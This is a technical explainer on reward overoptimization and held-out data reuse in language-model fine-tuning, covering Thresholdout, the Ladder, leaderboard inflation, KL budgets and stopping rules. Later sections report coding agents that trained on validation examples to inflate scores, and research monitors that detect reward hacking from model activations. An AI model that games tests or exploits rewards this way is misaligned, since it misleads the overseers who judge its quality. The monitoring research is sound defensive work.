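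Another way to compare the procedures is the usual upper limit on KL divergence for best-of-n selection, which is 5.9 nats for 1,024 candidates and 0.8 for five. Five rounds of best-of-4 filtering also have an idealized value of 5.9 nats, but the equal values overstate the similarity between branching and filtering, because filtering applies that much selection to the answers for each prompt separately, while branching applies it once to the model as a whole.

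Choosing branches by an imperfect score can still improve the model. If the variance in scores between branches is half true quality and half shared error, and the two are independent, then half of the 5.1 standard deviations gained is real improvement. The held-out score can't separate the improvement from the error, so a developer who uses it to choose branches needs another score to judge the result.

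Jaderberg and colleagues took this precaution when they trained image generators. The Inception score, the standard measure of image quality, relies on an image classifier. To avoid fitting their models to the measure they would report, they selected models using a version based on a different, smaller classifier. The selection score rose from 6.39 for their best conventional model to 6.80, and the standard score rose from 6.45 to 6.89. The gain therefore didn't depend on quirks of the smaller classifier, though both versions could still reward the same flaws.

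## What happens when the same held-out data guide many runs?

Developers rarely train only once. After a run, they check where its held-out reward peaked, change the filter's threshold or the mix of prompts, and train again, usually scoring the new checkpoints on the same held-out prompts. This adaptive reuse makes later models depend on the prompts used to evaluate them, because each result shapes the next run. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the common practices that can overfit a held-out set this way.

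Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint within one run inflates its held-out score by an amount that grows very slowly with the number of checkpoints. Over many runs, the inflation can grow much faster because developers can combine lucky results as well as choose among them.

### Fixed and adaptive comparisons

Suppose a developer settles on k models before seeing any scores and tests them all on n prompts, with each answer scored between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value, combines with the union bound to give

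P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · e^(−2ε²n)

The number of prompts needed therefore grows only with log k. Estimating every score to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent probability takes about 4,600 prompts for one model, 10,400 for 100 models and 16,100 for 10,000 models.

This calculation fails when earlier scores influence later models. The developer still tests only k models, but different scores would have led to different models, and the bound has to cover all of them. If each result can lead to one of two choices for the next run, k results can lead to 2^k models. The number of prompts the bound requires grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so it is now proportional to k. In the worst case, this requirement is unavoidable if the developer sees ordinary averages, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of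 their work. Collecting fresh prompts for every test would also take data in proportion to k.

### Fitting pure noise

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how an analyst can get a high score without learning anything. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. The analyst does the following:

1. Fill in k answer sheets by flipping coins, and submit each one for a score.
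2. Keep the sheets that scored at least 50 percent.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the kept sheets.

Each kept sheet is, by luck, right slightly more than half the time on these questions, and the vote adds up the small advantages. The table gives the average score on this test, calculated with the normal approximation. Accuracy on new questions is 50 percent in every case.

| Random sheets | Highest-scoring sheet | Majority vote |
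|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 54% |
| 100 | 56% | 60% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% |

The inflation from picking the best sheet grows with √(log k), while the inflation from combining sheets grows with √k.

Dwork and colleagues got a similar result with a procedure that seems careful. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if it correlated with the label in the training data and the held-out data confirmed the correlation. A classifier built from 500 of these variables scored over 63 percent on the held-out data but 50 percent on fresh data.

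If a developer tries 100 small changes to the filter and then combines all those that raised the held-out reward, the combined run may score well on the held-out prompts even if none of the changes really helps.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls what the developer learns from the held-out data:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget of disagreements. Add random noise to the threshold.
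2. For each new model, compute its average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold (with more noise added for each comparison), return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus noise, subtract one from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When the averages agree, the developer learns only that they agree. When they disagree, the noise hides the influence of any single example. This method applies differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to publish statistics without exposing anyone's records.

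With high probability, every answer is close to the model's true average on new data, even if the developer chooses each model after seeing the earlier answers. The number of questions can be exponential in n, the number of held-out examples, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n². The proof requires more cautious settings than Dwork and colleagues used in their noise experiment, but the algorithm still prevented overfitting in that experiment, and its answers were off by up to 0.04.

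In filter-then-fine-tune training, both averages would have to come from the same scorer. The filtering prompts are a poor choice for the training average, since a model that memorizes them will make the two averages differ and quickly use up the budget. A second set of prompts that developers can inspect freely but never train on would work better.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler algorithm for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public ranking. For scores where higher is better, it works like this:

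1. Compute the new model's held-out score.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than a margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a margin of 0.03, the Ladder would report the six held-out scores from the first section (0.58, 0.63, 0.61, 0.64, 0.62 and 0.60) as 0.57 and then 0.63 five times. The developer would never see a decline, so a rule that counts declines would never stop the run. A rule that counts rounds since the last reported improvement would still work. The developer would keep round 2 instead of round 4, which scored 0.01 higher, but that difference could easily be chance.

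The Ladder works because scores between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times. This limits the number of possible histories, and so the number of models the bound has to cover. The error in the best reported score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas with ordinary scoring it can reach order √(k/n). A version without a preset margin requires each improvement to exceed one standard error of the paired difference. When Blum and Hardt attacked this version with random answer sheets, the inflation stayed small. On 1,785 real competition entries, this version produced nearly the same rankings as ordinary scoring.

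The protection weakens if several teams query the same held-out set separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

A stricter version returns a single bit, so the developer learns only whether the model improved on the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) calculate the middle row of this table in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, and the same counting argument gives the other two. All three rows assume 50 models, 5,000 held-out examples and 95 percent confidence.

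| What the developer sees | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| No scores until all 50 models are fixed | ±2.8 points |
| "Improved" or "not improved", with at most 7 improvements | ±4.7 points |
| The exact score after each test | ±20.5 points |

The last figure allows for the worst possible use of every score, so it says little about the error to expect from ordinary development.

### Why a biased reward model gets through

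Both algorithms keep the reported score close to the same scorer's average on new prompts. If the scorer is biased, that average is biased too.

In the first section's example of overoptimization, the training reward rose by 0.06 between rounds 3 and 4, on both training prompts and new prompts, while gold reward fell. In both rounds, the training and held-out averages would normally differ by less than a Thresholdout threshold of 0.04, so Thresholdout would return the training averages, 0.80 and 0.86. Both are within 0.02 of the average training reward on new prompts, but the model has become worse. The Ladder, with a margin of 0.03, would report round 4 as an improvement.

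The same goes for any error that a separate held-out reward model shares with the training reward. If both score long answers too highly, developers who use the held-out model to guide 50 runs will tend to choose settings that produce long answers, and limiting the feedback won't prevent this.

### Reuse often does less harm than the worst case

Evidence from ordinary machine learning is fairly reassuring. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, after researchers had reused the original test sets for almost a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

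Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest ones. If overfitting to the old tests had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they followed years of tuning on those tests. Instead, the order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones lost less. An extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on ImageNet.

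Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants could check their public scores throughout, but the final scores came from data that gave them no feedback. Even among the top entries, any overfitting usually amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test examples and another whose roughly 4,000 public test examples came from seven people. A held-out set of a few hundred closely related prompts may be more like these test sets than like those in a typical competition.

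Blum and Hardt suggest that the results are mild partly because analysts who use a held-out set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found no overfitting to the validation score in about 60 percent of the automated searches for training settings that it analyzed.

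Bertran and colleagues tested AI agents that designed and trained models for eight tasks, including a reward model for human preferences. The agents saw only validation scores, in some cases over several hundred attempts, and those scores stayed close to the ones on untouched data. Agents that received only the single bit did at least as well. On the five classification tasks, their scores on validation and untouched data differed by no more than 1.9 points.

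The researchers think that reusing the held-out data did little harm because good strategies can be described briefly. A fresh agent given a summary of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) matched the original, within a 5 percent margin, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Relatively few strategies can be described in so few words, so there are fewer chances for one to score well on the held-out data by luck.

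But when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agent had trained on validation examples. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of five runs had an error score of 0.05 on the data it optimized and 0.59 on held-out data, although the agents knew that memorizing examples wouldn't help. Developers who let agents run the search should keep the held-out prompts where the agents can't read them.

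### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Reuse seems to be a bigger problem when developers can test many models and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. (This Singh is not the lead author of the ReST-EM paper.) The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there shortly before releasing Llama 4. Companies could withhold the scores of variants they didn't release. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

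To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators disputed the size of the effect. They pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that a simulation in the paper, which showed a much larger boost, used an arbitrary spread of scores. They estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this boost shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. They said that any company could test variants under a policy that had been public since March 2024. If a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, they planned to mark its score as provisional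 until 2,000 new votes came in.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when their intervals overlap, so the overlap doesn't answer the criticism. The intervals for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's lower estimate is consistent with this because it assumes more votes per model, and therefore less noise. New votes reduce the inflation, but if the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones removes only half of it.

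New votes can't correct for a real preference that has little to do with quality, so a variant that wins because visitors like its style will keep winning. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to votes by people.

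### A loop with a confirmation gate

Developers can check each change on a second held-out set before adopting it, instead of limiting what they see. In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) automated this process for an AI agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model examined the agent's failures and proposed changes to its prompt or how it retrieved information. The model's weights stayed fixed. Each proposal had to pass basic code checks, improve results on 50 working questions, and then not lower accuracy on 100 separate confirmation questions.

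Over five runs, each with the questions divided differently, the model proposed 44 changes. One failed the code checks, 27 failed on the working questions and two failed on the confirmation questions. The loop adopted the other 14. Accuracy on the confirmation questions ended 5 to 10 points higher in four runs and 1 point higher in the fifth.

The confirmation gate passed 14 of the 16 changes that reached it, partly because it accepted any change that didn't lower the score. A useless change would pass at least half the time. With 100 questions and the amount of disagreement seen in these runs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a useless change that passed would appear to help by almost 3 points on average.

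In the fifth run, this leniency let through changes with little or no measured gain. The run adopted six changes, five of them to the prompt, and the prompt changes measured +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points at the gate. Requiring an improvement of one standard error, as in the Ladder, would have rejected the three that gained one point or less. Nakajima recommends a stricter threshold and a rule for stopping when gains level off.

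The reported gains were measured on the confirmation questions, which the loop had already used for several decisions in the same run. Nakajima acknowledges that an unbiased estimate needs a third set of questions.

### Dividing the data, and when to retire each part

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a division for AI agents that enter machine-learning competitions. The agents train on 80 percent of the labeled data. Scores on another 10 percent guide the search, and scores on the last 10 percent determine which model is submitted to the competition's own untouched test. The researchers blame noisy evaluation for the declines that earlier studies had called overfitting, so part of the benefit may come from scoring every candidate the same way.

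For filter-then-fine-tune training, a developer with 10,000 prompts could divide them as follows. The sizes and limits are suggestions.

| Set | Prompts | Purpose | Scorer | When to retire it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 6,000 | Generating and selecting training answers | Training reward | Drop a prompt once all its answers pass in two successive rounds |
| Stopping | 2,000 | Ending runs, choosing checkpoints, comparing runs | A reward model with different pretraining and labels, or an answer checker | After it has guided about 20 runs |
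| Final test | 2,000 | Estimating the chosen checkpoint's quality | Human raters, or a checker that training didn't use | After one use |

In the earlier example of a two-point decline, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 1 point with 2,000 stopping prompts. With 2,000 final prompts, a 95 percent interval around an accuracy of 70 percent is about ±2 points. Closely related prompts should go into the same set, and any preference data used to train the reward models needs dividing too.

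The limit of 20 runs comes from the answer-sheet example, where combining 20 past scores inflates the result no more than picking the best of 20, whatever the size of the test. With more than 20 scores, combining them inflates the result more than picking the best one. The limit assumes one result per run. If a developer studies every round's score before designing the next run, each of those scores counts toward the limit.

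Prompts can move from the final test set to the stopping set, and from there to the filtering set, but never in the other direction. If a developer trains again because the final test result was disappointing, the test set has guided a run. It now belongs with the stopping data, and the next estimate needs new test prompts.

When the final result falls short of the stopping score, the developer should also apply the stopping scorer to the final prompts. If the score is lower than on the stopping prompts by more than chance would explain, and both sets of prompts came from the same source, the runs have overfit the stopping prompts and the developer needs new ones. If the stopping scorer still gives high scores but the final scorer gives low ones, new prompts won't help, and the developer needs a different stopping scorer.

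## Can one decide when to stop without a held-out score?

Producing a held-out score requires prompts and labels, and the score becomes less reliable the more runs it guides. Developers can instead stop based on a theoretical guarantee, at a set distance from the starting model, when a network's internal representations show signs of exploitation, or after a fixed number of rounds. These rules don't require a held-out score during the run, but each depends on a number or a set of examples that developers usually have to get by measuring true quality at some other time.

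### Stopping while improvement is still guaranteed

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops training before true reward falls, as long as the developer knows roughly how far the training reward is from the true one.

The rule is easiest to see with one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. A model is then three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. Suppose the training reward is 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, while the true reward is 0.8 for A, 1.0 for B and 0 for C. Each average reward rises fastest in one direction across the triangle, so we can treat a reward function as a direction and measure the angle between two of them. Here the angle is about 22 degrees. If it were zero, the two rewards would rank all models identically.

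Training starts from equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the training reward fastest:

1. The model first moves straight along the training reward's direction, until the probability of C is zero, A is at 0.56 and B is at 0.44. The true reward rises from 0.60 to 0.89.
2. The probability of C can't go below zero, so the model turns and moves along the edge of the triangle, from B toward A. The training reward keeps rising, but the true reward falls to 0.80 by the time the model always answers A.

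A step raises the true reward if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true reward's direction. The developer doesn't know that direction, but suppose they know it is within θ of the training reward's. A step at an angle φ to the training reward is then at most φ + θ from the true reward, so it can't do harm while φ is at most 90° − θ. The training reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, which gives the rule:

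stop when (training reward gained / distance moved) < sin θ × (the highest possible rate)

In the example, the model gains training reward at the highest possible rate until it reaches the edge, and then at 0.19 of that rate. This is below the sine of 22 degrees, 0.37, so the developer stops at the edge and keeps a true reward of 0.89. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but its theorem agrees with the rule here.) If the training reward had been exactly right, stopping there would have meant missing a rise from 0.91 to 1.00.

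The same geometry holds for tasks with many steps if the answer probabilities are replaced by how often the model takes each action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They made each training reward by mixing the true reward with a random one, so they could calculate the angle. Without the rule, true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. With the rule, it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the attainable reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem.

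The loss is large because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would start to fall. At that point, usually only one of them would fall, and most of the others would still rise. In about four fifths of the experiments, the true reward never declined, so stopping early could only lower it. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

For a language model, the vector of frequencies has an entry for every possible answer to every prompt. A developer could only estimate distances between such vectors from samples, and KL divergence measures something different. The angle is even harder to find, because it depends on the true reward of every answer, including strange ones the model doesn't give yet. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of preference data or from expert judgments, but a set of expert judgments is itself a held-out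 score. An estimate based on ordinary answers is also likely to be too small, since reward models tend to make their worst mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Overestimating the angle only makes training stop too soon, but if the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would have without the rule.

### Limiting the distance from the starting model

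A KL limit is much easier to apply and requires no labels. After each round, the developer uses a sample of the new model's answers to estimate its KL divergence from the starting model, and stops when the estimate exceeds the limit. In reinforcement learning, developers more often subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward, which makes training settle at some distance from the starting model without a set limit.

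Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several strengths of this KL penalty. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. They therefore liken the penalty's effect on gold reward to stopping an unpenalized run early.

The resulting models were probably different, though. At the same KL, the penalized models had a higher training reward, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and true quality. When readers asked about this in an online discussion of the paper, the researchers guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given KL and that the extra steps may add some exploitation. They had judged the equivalence from overlapping curves and had not measured how much the two kinds of model differed. They had seen the result change with other hyperparameters (training settings),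 and they trusted it less than the paper's other findings.

A more basic weakness of KL is that almost any budget leaves room for small, targeted changes. Suppose that on 1 percent of prompts a model always gives a harmful answer that the starting model gives one time in a million. This adds only 0.01 × log(1,000,000), or 0.14 nats, about a tenth of what one later round of best-of-4 adds in the idealized calculation. A tight budget may even make crude exploits more likely. In direct preference training, Rafailov and colleagues found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

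### How large should the KL budget be?

The right budget depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A reward model trained on M comparisons has seen at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of these are suitable for a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates. The gain is then at most about σ√(2 log 2pM), by the same argument that limited selection optimism. Separately, a model that stays within K nats of the starting model can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these give

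gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, so the budget should grow only with log M. Doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.7 nats to the budget, or half a round of idealized best-of-4 filtering. Multiplying it by 100 adds 4.6 nats, or a little over three rounds. These conversions are rough because the upper and lower bounds leave the useful budget uncertain by about a factor of two.

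The experiments support the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues had their 70-billion-parameter gold model compare 300 pairs of answers to each of up to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They then used the resulting reward models to select the best of up to 8,192 answers (about 8 nats) to each of 128 new prompts. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, this is how well four formulas explained the peak gain in gold reward:

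| Peak gain grows with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than the square root of log M for this reward model (95.4 versus 95.1 percent). Without noise, the square root fitted best for the larger reward models. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

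These fits give the height of the peak, but a developer deciding when to stop needs to know its location. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have, and they selected among sampled answers without training a language model. Their theory also sets a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict a decline. An ideal reward model would give unfamiliar answers an average score, and true quality would level off. With a real reward model, how far quality falls depends on how much the model overrates those answers.

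The fraction p is also unknown. A developer could use a held-out score to find a good budget for one reward model, then adjust it by the logarithm when the amount of preference data changes. This works only while the training method stays the same, because methods differ in how much KL they use.

### Looking for exploitation in internal representations

Some detectors look for a change in the kind of answers a model gives, using the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer to 128 or 256 numbers. Its training rewards it for keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalizes it for keeping anything else. They then measure overoptimization in four steps:

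1. Compress a set of answers from the starting model, and record their average and how they vary.
2. Compress answers from the model in training, and measure each one's distance from that average, relative to the normal variation.
3. Calculate how likely a distance at least that large would be for an answer from the starting model.
4. Report the share of answers for which this probability is below 1 percent.

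If the answers hadn't changed, the share would be about 1 percent. During reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward, because they were repetitive, overcautious or off topic, consistently appeared as outliers. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, proposed a different index of the same kind of deviation.

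In a test with Llama 2 7B, stopping on this signal substantially improved the results of training with a standard reward model and worked better than using a KL penalty. Most of the paper's win rates, however, measure how well InfoRM works as a training reward. With the same language model and helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained model's answers 58.5 percent of the time and the standard version's 13.9 percent, with ties on the rest. Against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, InfoRM won 64.4 percent of comparisons on those prompts and lost 9.9 percent, but with Qwen2.5 7B on harmlessness prompts it won 29.7 percent and lost 37.8 percent.

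An outlier is an answer unlike the starting model's, but not necessarily a worse one. The method could therefore flag a model that learned a better way to answer, and might miss one that only slightly exaggerated a common fault. It also needs InfoRM, because Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's representations didn't reliably match the exploitative answers.

Other detectors look for a particular fault. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built one for a 20-billion-parameter coding model before it had learned to exploit its tests. A separate language model wrote example solutions that used an exploit, considered one and rejected it, or never considered one. The researchers fed these to the coding model and trained the detector on the coding model's internal activity. After reinforcement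 learning had made exploits frequent, they ran the unchanged detector on 553 of the model's answers. It flagged every answer that used an exploit and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of these, a language model acting as judge found reasoning related to an exploit.

This is impressive because the monitor had seen no answers from the later model. But the researchers knew which fault to expect and could give examples of it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also starts from known faults. It trains a monitor on one harmless model and one fine-tuned entirely on exploitative examples, then applies it to models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data.

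To use such a detector for stopping, a developer would track the share of answers it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its detectors' threshold so that they flag 5 percent of harmless validation examples. If 5 percent of a checkpoint's answers were exploitative and the detector caught 80 percent of them, it would flag about 8.8 percent of all answers. With 2,000 answers per checkpoint, the standard error is about half a point, so the rise from 5 percent would be clear. This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent as the model's style changes, which developers would need to check by reading some of the flagged answers.

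Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used their monitor to guide training, and exploitation stayed near zero even when they doubled the run length. A developer who guides training with a monitor needs a different signal for stopping, because the monitor influences what the model learns.

### Fixing the number of rounds in advance

The simplest rule is to run two or three rounds and keep the last checkpoint. It needs no measurements during the run, but the best number of rounds depends on the reward model. The table shows how much of the best possible gain a developer keeps when the peak is at different distances d (the square root of the KL), using the idealized best-of-4 rounds and the best-of-n curve from earlier.

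| Fixed limit | Poor reward model (peak at d = 1) | Medium (d = 2) | Good (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 96% | 64% | 36% |
| 2 rounds | 87% | 90% | 56% |
| 3 rounds | 39% | 99% | 69% |
| 4 rounds | −28% | 100% | 78% |

If a developer doesn't know which column applies, two rounds give the best worst-case result, keeping at least 56 percent. Four rounds would leave the model worse than it started if the reward model were poor. Selection is usually weaker in real rounds than in this idealization, so the safe number of rounds may be somewhat higher.

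A fixed limit stops healthy and overoptimizing runs alike, so its accuracy depends on how common overoptimization is. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues where 20 percent of the reinforcement learning runs overoptimized, only 20 percent of the runs that a fixed limit stopped were overoptimizing, compared with 89 percent for a rule that waits for two consecutive declines in an evaluation score. When 80 percent of the runs overoptimized, the fixed limit's figure rose to 78 percent, but only because there were fewer healthy runs to stop by mistake.

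### What each rule assumes, and how to combine them

| Rule | What the developer must have | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed improvement | An upper limit on the angle between training and true reward | Quality can fall if the limit is too small |
| KL limit | A budget suited to the training method and reward model | Training stops too early or too late, and small harmful changes get through |
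| Share of outliers | An InfoRM reward model, and reason to think unusual answers are worse | Training stops because of good changes, or continues despite familiar faults |
| Monitor for a known fault | Realistic examples of the fault | Unforeseen faults go unnoticed |
| Fixed number of rounds | An idea of where the peak usually falls | Training stops too early or too late |
| Held-out score | A scorer that avoids most of the training reward's errors | Training stops too late or never |

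One can easily combine a KL or round limit with a held-out score by stopping as soon as the score declines or the run reaches the limit. This helps most when the held-out score shares errors with the training reward. In the earlier example where the held-out score missed 40 percent of the damage, a limit of five rounds would have kept a gain of 0.95 instead of 0.65. If a better reward model had delayed the peak until round 12, the same limit would still have kept 85 percent of the best gain.

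A detector works better as a veto than as part of an average score, because in an average a high score elsewhere can offset exploitation. The developer discards any checkpoint with a clear rise in flagged answers, then picks the one with the highest held-out score from the rest. The angle-based rule is harder to combine because the angle is so uncertain, but a sharp fall in the training reward gained per round is still a reason to look at the answers more closely.

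Stopping rules that ignore the held-out score also keep it free of the upward bias that comes from using it to choose a checkpoint. A few dozen held-out prompts are too few to choose a checkpoint reliably, so a developer with only that many might do better to fix the number of rounds from past experience and use all the prompts for one final estimate.
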